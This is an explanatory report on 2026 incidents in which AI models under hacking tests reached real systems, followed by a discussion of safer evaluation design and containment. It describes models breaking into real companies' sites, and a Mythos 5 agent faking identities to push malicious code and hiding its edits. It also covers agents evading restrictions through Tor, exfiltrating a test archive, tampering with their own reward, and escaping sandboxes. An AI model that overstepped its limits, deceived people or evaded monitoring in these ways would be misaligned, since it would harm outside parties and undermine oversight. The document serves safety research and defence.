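OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website in Irregular's tests. Irregular had told OpenAI about the attack on 29 July. The circumstances were almost the same as for Opus 4.7. The instructions ruled out internet access, the connection was open, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness, then found and used credentials for the site.

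Meta confirmed a similar case the next day. It said that Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and, citing an unnamed source, reported that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) what else the model had done.

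Google's case became public only in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google then confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies in May during a test by Irregular. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, one company shared its name with a fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password. Gemini also searched the web for the fictional company's name, found credentials that other companies had left exposed in public repositories, and used them.

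Google said that Gemini had stopped by itself each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company saw no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, because the model got into three companies before it stopped. Irregular said it had told all the affected developers in late July, so outsiders trying to count such accidents in August were missing three that Google could have disclosed.

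Irregular's account focuses on the scenario in which the invented company shared its name with a real one. That scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company get into a database of sensitive information. Irregular normally checks that an invented name does not belong to a real company, but the real company's domain was little known and Irregular's staff missed it. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses of its target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within them. In a handful of runs, models from several customers targeted the real domain, often hundreds of steps into the task.

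Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that they were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to carry out. It also traced the problem to a single scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that each of its incidents arose in a different one. A shared name explains what Opus 4.7 did, but Mythos 5 and the research model reached real companies by other routes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reported that security experts complained that the account left key questions unanswered. Among other omissions, the account did not give the total number of incidents.

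Irregular also wrote that the real domain lacked several common protections, which made it easy for most leading models to exploit. Anthropic's models had likewise relied on weak passwords and other basic faults. A model can guess a weak password even if it is far below a threshold for dangerous hacking, so testing even a probably harmless model with an open internet connection is risky.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

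AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated networks, one of them new. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

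| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 1 in 12 of AISI's runs went wrong, and about 1 in 5 of its runs with Mythos 5. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI also counted failed attempts and misuse of other people's services. AISI's runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so one of its two actions depended partly on an earlier run.

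In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Nobody read the messages before they reached strangers, unlike in ARC's TaskRabbit episode.

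AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that alert people prevented it rather than a technical barrier.

The discovery was also partly luck. On the morning of 28 July, a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. One agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the open-source project. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had lasted three days. It might have continued for longer if the agent had not tried to disguise its traffic.

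AISI gave several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions left the agent believing that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack and some systems that they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. AISI had thought such rules unnecessary for models with safety training.

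The institute had accepted the risk of open access with earlier, weaker models and admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It now wants staff to justify internet access for each test. It also plans to monitor runs as they happen, check that tasks have a legitimate solution, and design tests assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its remit.

### Faulty tests or misaligned models

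In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The company argued that its models had been pursuing the task it gave them, that its own instructions had led them to a false belief, and that they had used a connection somebody else left open. It was encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

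Irregular similarly did not think that the incident with the shared name revealed anything notable about any particular model's behaviour. According to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, Google also did not count its case as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) accepted that the tests were at fault but rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse, and called for federal standards for testing and containment.

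Anthropic changed its position on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed operational security and the confusing set-up of the tests, but it also blamed two faults in the models, motivated reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue) and recklessness (willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task). The September assessment withdrew the July claim about what the models had believed, and Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

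The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised signs of the real internet at only 1 per cent of its steps. So it could interpret the evidence correctly, but rarely did so while working on its task.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without the extra signs. If a false belief had been the main cause, weakening that belief should have made more difference. The model abandoned its original route only when Anthropic inserted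 an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22 per cent of replays.

At that point, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23 per cent. All of them faced the same faulty test, so the fault alone cannot explain what Mythos 5 did.

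Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it regrets releasing a version of Mythos 5 trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. It had trained another version partly on such tasks, but employees found the released version much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of these tasks showed less biased reasoning, with a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4 for the released model.

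For Opus 4.7, the evidence suggests that the test was more at fault than the model. Further proof that the company was real made no difference, which is unsurprising because the model already accepted this. In replays of the original situation, the model interacted with the real site about 69 per cent of the time. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading, and a firm prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. A sentence defining the test's scope would probably have prevented the incident that Anthropic considered the most damaging. The model was still partly at fault, because it attacked a company it knew to be real without checking that it had permission.

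Much of the optimism in July rested on the research model's decision to stop. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. It might still have stopped later, but the original outcome was probably lucky. Google has published no comparable test of Gemini, so Gemini's three stops are weak evidence that it would stop again. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the research model abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always gave up within four steps of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up during its actual run, but the test did not allow it to.

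Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents, regardless of the model. Once the connection was open, the result depended heavily on the model and its instructions. A developer that blames only the test can repair it and carry on, but a reckless model remains a risk wherever it has legitimate access to the internet.

AISI's runs are therefore particularly important, because Mythos 5 again acted against outsiders even though nobody had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic's assurance that Claude never tried to hide what it was doing covers only the four incidents at Irregular. At AISI, an agent running the same model disguised its earlier activity when people became suspicious. AISI says it does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and some of its instructions were faulty too. The runs are evidence against the purely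 operational explanation, but they do not show how often the model would behave this way elsewhere.

Newer models appear to be safer, though not reliably safe. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task that could not be solved within the permitted scope and ran each model on it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that something about the situation was fake. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between the models are more informative than the rates themselves. In one of the replays, Opus 5 was placed at the point where the research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours, and it almost always continued the attack.

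Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which used AI models to grade most of the experiments. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. No findings had appeared by early October 2026. AISI is arranging for METR to review AISI's own runs separately, and Anthropic has promised to assess what Mythos 5 did in those runs.

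## Why more revealing tests are often more dangerous

An evaluator could make a hacking test almost entirely safe by giving the model no tools, allowing it one short attempt and keeping all its usual safeguards on, but the test would reveal very little. Most ways to strengthen a test give the model more freedom, time or skill, which it can also use for something other than its task.

In the notation of the simple comparison, such a remedy raises *s*, the chance that the tests show a capability the model has. It also raises *a′*, the chance that a model with the capability causes an accident. If Δ*s* and Δ*a′* are the two increases, the remedy is worthwhile when

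Δ*s* · *d* · *H* > Δ*a′* · *A*

If an accident would do as much harm as a missed capability, and findings change the developer's decision half the time, a test feature that adds one percentage point of accident risk must raise *s* by more than two points to be justified. Some features of the 2026 tests raised *a′* without raising *s*, so no value of *H* can justify them.

### Switching safeguards off

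Testers have to turn off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. According to OpenAI, the classifiers on its products would have flagged its agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe well before the attack on Hugging Face, because the assigned task was to write a working exploit, which the classifiers are meant to block. With them on, the test would have measured the classifiers rather than the agents' ability. Anthropic gives much the same reason for letting outside evaluators use its models with reduced safeguards. It also notes that hacking tests favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, so the tests remove a barrier while encouraging the behaviour it would have stopped.

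The July test also lacked two safeguards that don't block hacking itself: the system prompt, which gives customers' agents standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions needing special permission. When OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, though the result is preliminary and the agents were not trying to get past a reviewer. An evaluator could leave a reviewer on and still learn whether a model can exploit a flaw, if the reviewer allows attacks on the permitted target.

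After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what appears to be the same test. Each task contains the permitted target and a realistic internal package registry that the agent has no permission to attack. OpenAI planted a flaw in the registry that lets an agent become its administrator and steal the flag.

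In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from one of its products instead of the brief, generic prompts it uses to test research models. OpenAI says the product was ChatGPT in one passage and Codex, its coding tool, in another.

If this set-up left the exploit scores unchanged, OpenAI could have learned nearly as much with a hundredth of the danger. OpenAI published the fall in attacks without ExploitGym scores for the two set-ups, and no other source shows whether the scores changed. The product's harness might raise them, since its makers designed it to help models finish long tasks. But a prompt urging restraint could make a model hesitate over aggressive steps that the task permits, or give up sooner. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the figure does not show which of them reduced the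 attacks.

The missing scores could change the decision. In the first invented example, where *s* was 0.7, cutting *a′* a hundredfold prevents almost all of the 0.5 units of added harm. But if the safer set-up also lowers *s* below about 0.68, the evaluator loses more than it gains. If *a′* is 0.4 in the original test, that test does more harm than good, and the safer set-up is better even if it halves *s*. After the agents took over the package server in June, OpenAI had good reason to think that its test was closer to the second case.

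### Internet access and realistic targets

Real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up their targets. AISI gave its agents live internet access in July so that they could do the same. An evaluator who supplies a fixed set of tools may miss a model's skill at finding better ones. But on the live internet, the model's mistakes can harm people who never agreed to be part of the test.

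AISI has since obtained some of its strongest results offline. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with the security company SpecterOps. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research, and AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. The agents were told only to take control of the research area. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that AISI kept the internet off throughout. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

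A closed network can still give the wrong impression of what would happen elsewhere. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy differed from a normal company in having no defenders, cloud services, real users or old, half-forgotten systems, and its Windows machines ran without one of their usual protections. Some of these differences make an attack easier, but old systems would probably have given the models more weaknesses to use. AISI also thinks that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could have improved the results.

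The network also had a misconfigured router, which let the models disguise their traffic as internal and skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. This made AISI's results somewhat less accurate, but unlike Irregular's open connection, it could not expose anyone else because the internet was off.

Testing a model on real software creates a danger even in a sealed environment. Flaws invented for a test are easy to control, but a model that exploits them might fail against software that professionals have spent years hardening. Some of the challenges in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* therefore require the model to find new flaws in real software. Astra found and exploited several, including some in widely used software and in mobile systems. This is much better evidence of ability than a score on old flaws it may have seen in training. But the evaluator then holds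 working attacks on other people's systems, and anyone who steals the test records can use these attacks until the software's makers repair the flaws.

### Long runs and tasks that no model has solved

High token caps reveal more hacking ability, but they also give a model longer to look for other ways to succeed. In its ExploitGym runs, OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy. Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the unsanctioned message board.

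OpenAI's explanation is that its models rarely gave up and moved towards forbidden methods as they went on. This makes the last hours of a run the most dangerous. An agent probably tries the intended route first, so once it starts probing its sandbox, the rest of the run may reveal little more about the flaw it was meant to exploit. But the successes that appear only under a high cap also come late, so an evaluator who ends every run early will miss them.

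The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model in OpenAI's internal testing has ever solved. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. The risks of long runs and unsolved tasks compound, because a run on an impossible task can't end in success and continues until the agent gives up or the budget runs out.

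OpenAI reports that no model has solved the 198 tasks, but some may be very hard rather than impossible. Deleting all 198 would remove those too. They are the tasks most worth keeping, because the first model to solve one shows a capability that no earlier model has shown. If AISI had dropped every test that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve, it would have lost Zero Energy and missed the improvement in that model's successors. An evaluator needs separate proof that a task has a solution, such as a working exploit written by a human expert.

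Longer runs can also make a task impossible by outlasting the test environment. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. In the Anthropic incident where a research model lost its target, the environment had shut the target machine down after 24 hours. If an evaluator raises the token cap without checking for such time limits, a model could be unable to finish its task but still have a large token budget and no legitimate way to use it.

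### Many runs

Repeating a test reveals abilities that a model shows only occasionally. If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, 100 runs have a 63 per cent chance of including a success, and 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance.

The benefit of extra runs levels off much sooner than the danger. Suppose each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident. Going from 100 runs to 300 adds 32 percentage points to the chance of seeing the ability and about 2 points to the chance of an accident, which easily meets the two-to-one requirement. Going from 300 to 1,000 adds only 5 points to the chance of seeing the ability and more than 6 to the chance of an accident, so with these numbers the extra runs are no longer worth it.

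Even this calculation understates the risk if one run can help the next. On 19 July, agents running a different research model at OpenAI found signing keys and code for forging logins that agents from the earlier runs had left in the package server's cache. The new agents used them to become administrators of the server without having to break in again. When runs share a server, or anything else that keeps files from one run to the next, later runs may need almost no effort to repeat a break-in that was difficult the first time.

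### Dangers that buy no information

Choices about safeguards, internet access, tokens and repetition involve a trade-off, at least up to a point, between the risk of missing a capability and the risk of an accident. Impossible tasks, false statements about the environment and unstated scope involve no such trade-off in a capability test. They made accidents more likely in 2026 and gave evaluators no useful information about what a model could do.

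An impossible task can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one, because both fail. It may also distort the rest of the test. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning about grading and monitoring in the planted-registry test was largely about whether the task was intentionally impossible. A model that has learned to expect broken tasks may suspect that a hard task is broken and look for a shortcut it would otherwise have no reason to try.

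In the accidents at Irregular, Anthropic's models were falsely told that they had no internet access. Anthropic now asks its partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A mistake in the network can make the old wording false, and a model that notices one false statement has reason to doubt the others. The new instruction still applies if the connection is open. The change has no drawback, since a model that stays off the internet has the same chance of solving the task under either wording.

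The Astra system card reports how the model behaved when instructions left the scope unclear. UK AISI put it in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets there in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When they ruled it out more explicitly, which still left the permitted route to the flag open, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent).

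A clear rule is very effective but not enough by itself. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model AISI had tested tried to cheat in at least some of its hacking evaluations. AISI defines cheating as any action that serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time.

Some rules do reduce what a test can show. A complete ban on the internet would have stopped AISI's agents from downloading tools. A narrower rule that allowed downloads but forbade agents to create accounts, log in or contact people would have kept most of the benefit of internet access. Evaluators may also want to use vague instructions and impossible tasks to learn whether a model respects limits that nobody has spelled out. But this tests what the model is inclined to do, so it doesn't need a live internet connection or a real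 victim.

Some accidents also make a test less accurate. The ExploitGym agents worked out flags without exploiting the intended flaws, so their answers no longer showed the skill being tested. One agent planted a doctored copy of a test machine in the package server's cache to get OpenAI's systems to load it as the agent's target. The agent could then have controlled the target and completed the task without finding a flaw. OpenAI found no evidence that any run loaded the copy. Blocking such shortcuts makes a test both safer and more accurate.

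### Simulated tests

People use the word "simulation" for two different kinds of test. Zero Energy consists of working software on virtual machines, so an attack succeeds there only if it really works. In a fully simulated test, there is no network. The model under test issues a command and another language model writes the output a computer might have returned, so nothing the first model does can reach a real system.

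AISI used the second method to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, in scenarios based on attacks that models had made on real open-source projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack (putting malicious code into software that others rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. These figures and the 60 in 499 in OpenAI's system card are separate measurements and should not be combined.

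Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never did, a difference that a simple score would not have shown. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI could observe this without needing a human maintainer to spot the malicious code in time, as one had in July.

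Anthropic used simulated tools to test a model that would have been reckless to connect to real systems. To see whether training environments that allow cheating could produce the behaviour seen in the summer's accidents, it trained a model of its Opus class on 80 real environments where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on those accidents, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of outside companies. The sandbox, the companies and their systems were all text generated by another model. The model also tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

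The experiment shows that cheating in training can make a model willing to do serious harm for a score. It does not show how far this explains the real accidents, and Anthropic says that flawed environments are not the only cause. The experiment also shows a limit of simulation as a safety measure. To satisfy a grader, the model gave advice on making biological weapons. Simulating a server prevents a real break-in, but advice written in a simulation is just as usable outside it. An evaluator still has to guard the records and the model's weights.

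A model may also behave differently in a simulation than in reality. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in them. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, AISI's figures are a much weaker guide to its behaviour on the live internet. But a model's belief that it is in a simulation is hardly reassuring, because Mythos 5 held much the same belief while publishing a malicious package on the real PyPI. AISI has begun further experiments into how much this suspicion affects Astra's behaviour.

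OpenAI measured how convincing one of its simulations was. It took 54,218 past coding tasks, had Astra carry out the next turn with simulated tools, and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated ones. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated record 42.6 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. Yet Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of its simulated runs, against 0.76 per cent in the original records. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because other models produced many of the original records. The tasks were also ordinary programming jobs, and a week-long attack on a company would be much harder to simulate.

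This suspicion also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. In simulations run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

The largest gap between simulated and real tests is in measuring capability. A language model simulating a package server does not reproduce the real server's unknown flaws. If the model under test tries a new exploit, the simulator's response is only a guess about whether it would work, and the result depends on that guess as much as on the tested model's skill. Fully simulated tests therefore suit questions about what a model is inclined to do, but testing whether it can break into hardened software requires real software, preferably on an isolated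 network.

Simulations also tend to contain only the dangers that their designers thought of. AISI built its supply-chain test after models had attacked real projects. The Hugging Face scenario would have been hard to write in advance, because it would have needed a rumour about a second check on the agents' scores and a package server that the agents could turn into a message board. AISI says that detecting failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical problem.

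### Training a model to be more dangerous

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that no prompt brings out, but it leaves the evaluator with a more dangerous model. The case for fine-tuning is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can train away the refusals and add new skills, and the developer can't recall the copies.

OpenAI faced this problem before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and other OpenAI staff, describes how the company tried to do what a capable attacker would do after the release, a method it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the model using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. For biology, it collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while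 training on them. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges and gave it an environment for writing and running code.

The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold in both fields. gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities compared with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

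OpenAI's main precaution was to release the ordinary model and keep the fine-tuned versions to itself. This offers limited protection, because others could repeat the training once they had the weights. But the best argument for the experiment is that if attackers can make the dangerous version anyway, the developer adds little danger by making it first, and can still cancel the release if the result is bad. Defenders of ARC's GPT-4 test made much the same argument, and it is more convincing here because releasing weights cannot be undone.

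The argument is weaker for a model whose weights stay secret. Customers can't fine-tune it freely, so the evaluator's version may be the most dangerous one, and a thief would gain more by stealing it than by stealing the ordinary version. Fine-tuning still shows what could happen if somebody stole the ordinary weights. Whether that justifies fine-tuning depends on how likely such a theft is and how well the developer can guard the fine-tuned model. An evaluator who wants to study a training method rather than a particular danger can avoid the problem by using a harmless stand-in, as Barnes proposes, such as training the model to make snide remarks instead of training it to deceive.

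A developer can also make a model more dangerous to test without intending to. OpenAI trained the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack for persistence and teamwork because both are useful, and its agents used both against another company. Nobody at OpenAI had to decide whether this experiment was worth the risk, whereas the team behind the gpt-oss study did. A rule that applied only to deliberate fine-tuning for danger would not have covered this model.

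### Leaks of test data and methods

A test can also help people who never use the model. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues warned that the materials for testing a dangerous capability, including the data and the elicitation methods, could help others build it. For the gpt-oss study, OpenAI had to assemble a set of training tasks about creating biological threats to find out how capable fine-tuning could make a model in biology. That set would save an attacker much of the same work.

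Elicitation methods are harder to keep secret because they have many other uses. The Naptime scaffold, which made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting memory flaws, would do the same for a model used by an attacker. But it also helped other evaluators see that their scores were too low. Keeping such a method secret would have left attackers to discover it for themselves, while developers kept relying on scores that understated what their models could do.

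Test questions and answers are more clearly worth protecting. Publishing them gives readers the most specific help and damages the test, since later models may learn the answers in training. But secrecy can fail in unexpected ways. During the July attack, one of OpenAI's agents downloaded a private archive belonging to CyberGym, another hacking test. It encrypted the archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page on Hugging Face. The encryption may have kept outsiders from reading the archive, but the test's owners no longer controlled where it was stored.

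A developer can keep the test questions secret and still publish the elicitation conditions that outsiders need, without helping an attacker much. The details of new flaws in real software, however, should go first to the software's makers, who need them to make repairs, and to everyone else only after the flaws are fixed.

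## How a test can be contained and watched

No single precaution would have prevented both the accidents at Irregular and the Hugging Face break-in. At Irregular, an internet connection was open, while in the Hugging Face break-in the agents got out through a package server. Since then, the organisations involved have published measures for every stage of a test. Suppose an evaluator plans to run a hacking test 1,000 times on a new model with its safeguards off. In each run, the model must break into a copy of a company's network and retrieve a flag.

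### Before the first run

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices. By default, the test runs in a sandbox without internet access, and the only outside connection is to the model's API. If a test needs more access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

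It is safer for the testing software to block internet access by default than to rely on staff to remember to block it. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, from the documentation for METR's testing software, describes a strict setting in which a sandbox can contact only the sites listed for that series of runs. If a task asks for internet access and nobody has listed a site, the software refuses the task, so forgetting the list stops the test instead of opening a connection.

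METR's software keeps some of the realism lost with a closed connection by offering a proxy outside the sandbox, which normally lets the model download material from the listed sites but not upload any. For example, the model can copy a public code repository but can't add to it. A rule like this would have hindered the agent in AISI's runs that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. But METR warns that the proxy restricts the type of request and not everything a request might carry, so a listed site is still not entirely safe.

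The evaluator's passwords and keys should stay outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how Inspect, the institute's free testing software, does this. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model generates, so the model never needs a key of its own. METR's software works the same way and rejects any test configuration that contains a key for the model's API, so an agent that takes over its sandbox can't steal such a key there. Keeping credentials outside doesn't make the test less accurate, since no hacking task depends on the evaluator's own credentials.

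Anthropic also requires evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. This addresses the misunderstanding with Irregular, in which an open connection went unnoticed. Reading the settings is a weak check, because a setting may not do what its author believes. It is better to try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails, which takes minutes and doesn't affect the scores.

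Anthropic's partners must also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents look for other routes when the intended one is blocked. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at AISI and the University of Oxford describe how they checked a benchmark of 18 tasks in which a model tries to escape from a sandbox. They wrote a working solution for each task, then gave the solution to a model to carry out. The second step catches faults that the first can miss, such as a target that is offline or a tool that doesn't work inside the test.

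This check limits how hard a test can be. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, its simulated company network, so human experts would first have to find a way in to certify that a network like that is solvable. As models improve, evaluators will want tasks that few experts can finish. For those tasks, they may have to accept some doubt about whether a solution exists and watch the runs more closely.

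The last step of preparation is to attack the sandbox. Anthropic wants the model that is about to be tested to do this, first by examining the configuration for weaknesses and then by trying to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Staff supervise closely, the internet stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

Marchand and colleagues used the same arrangement for their benchmark, with a container inside a virtual machine. (A container shares the core of its host's operating system, while a virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system.) During development, their models found four unintended escape routes that a human review had presumably missed, and the team closed them.

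Probing has to go on for a long time to give strong evidence that containment works. If 300 attempts all fail, the chance of escape per attempt could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Over the 1,000 runs in the example, that could mean about ten escapes if every agent tried equally hard to get out. The real number should be much lower, because most agents in an ordinary run never try. Anthropic likewise recommends testing at length because partners may go on to run an evaluation thousands of times.

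### What the instructions should say

The model's instructions are a safeguard separate from restrictions on the network itself. Anthropic asks its partners to state the targets, permitted actions and limits on network access in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase the limits as rules, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody has left a connection open.

A written scope also gives a monitor limits to enforce. Without one, neither software nor a person can easily tell whether an agent scanning a neighbouring machine is doing its task or exceeding it. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this difficulty in June, when they saw agents scanning the research network during a hacking test and let the run continue.

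Stating the scope by listing the targets can make a test easier than a real attack, because an attacker has to find out which machines exist. The evaluator in the example could instead permit everything within a range of addresses and let the model find the machines there.

A rule also works only if the model obeys it, and GPT-6 Astra occasionally broke even a fairly explicit one in AISI's simulations. AISI argues in its *Incident Report* that good containment should not depend on a model obeying its limits.

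### Isolation during the run

AISI's published protocol separates three kinds of isolation. Tool isolation limits what the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from taking over the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other systems it can reach. Evaluators choose how much of each a test needs, and AISI offers software for three levels of effort, from simple containers to virtual machines for the riskiest work.

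A hacking test has to give the model a wide range of tools, because a model that can't run code can't attack anything. Security on the host and the network therefore has to be stronger. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from its models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It controls the code's network access separately at the sandbox and in the wider cluster of computers, and has added controls to stop a compromised machine from changing its own access limits.

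OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its sandboxes share. Right after the July break-in, it removed the package server from this research environment. METR's software blocks connections between runs and can block an agent's network access to a part of the test that holds the answers. Separating runs also protects the accuracy of scores, which should reflect what one agent did and not what an earlier one left behind. But it rules out tests of how agents work together, unless the evaluator provides and watches a channel for that purpose.

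Strict isolation can make a model look less capable at hacking than it is. Under one of METR's strictest settings, the proxy accepts a connection before reaching the machine at the other end, so a model that scans an outside machine for open ports, the numbered entrances to its services, sees every port as open. In some set-ups, the model also can't use a simple signal to check whether a neighbouring machine is running. An evaluator who applies one strict configuration to every task could mistake these failures for a lack of skill. METR tells users to run tasks that need port scans or these signals separately, under other settings.

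### Why the layers must fail independently

Anthropic concluded after its accidents that it had been largely relying on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Adding layers helps a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that a test has three, and that each fails in 1 series of runs out of 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

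0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one series in a million. Now suppose that one fault can disable all three at once, and that it occurs in 1 series out of 1,000. The chance of an accident is then about 0.001001, a thousand times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared fault. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make practically no difference, while halving the chance of the shared fault would halve the whole risk.

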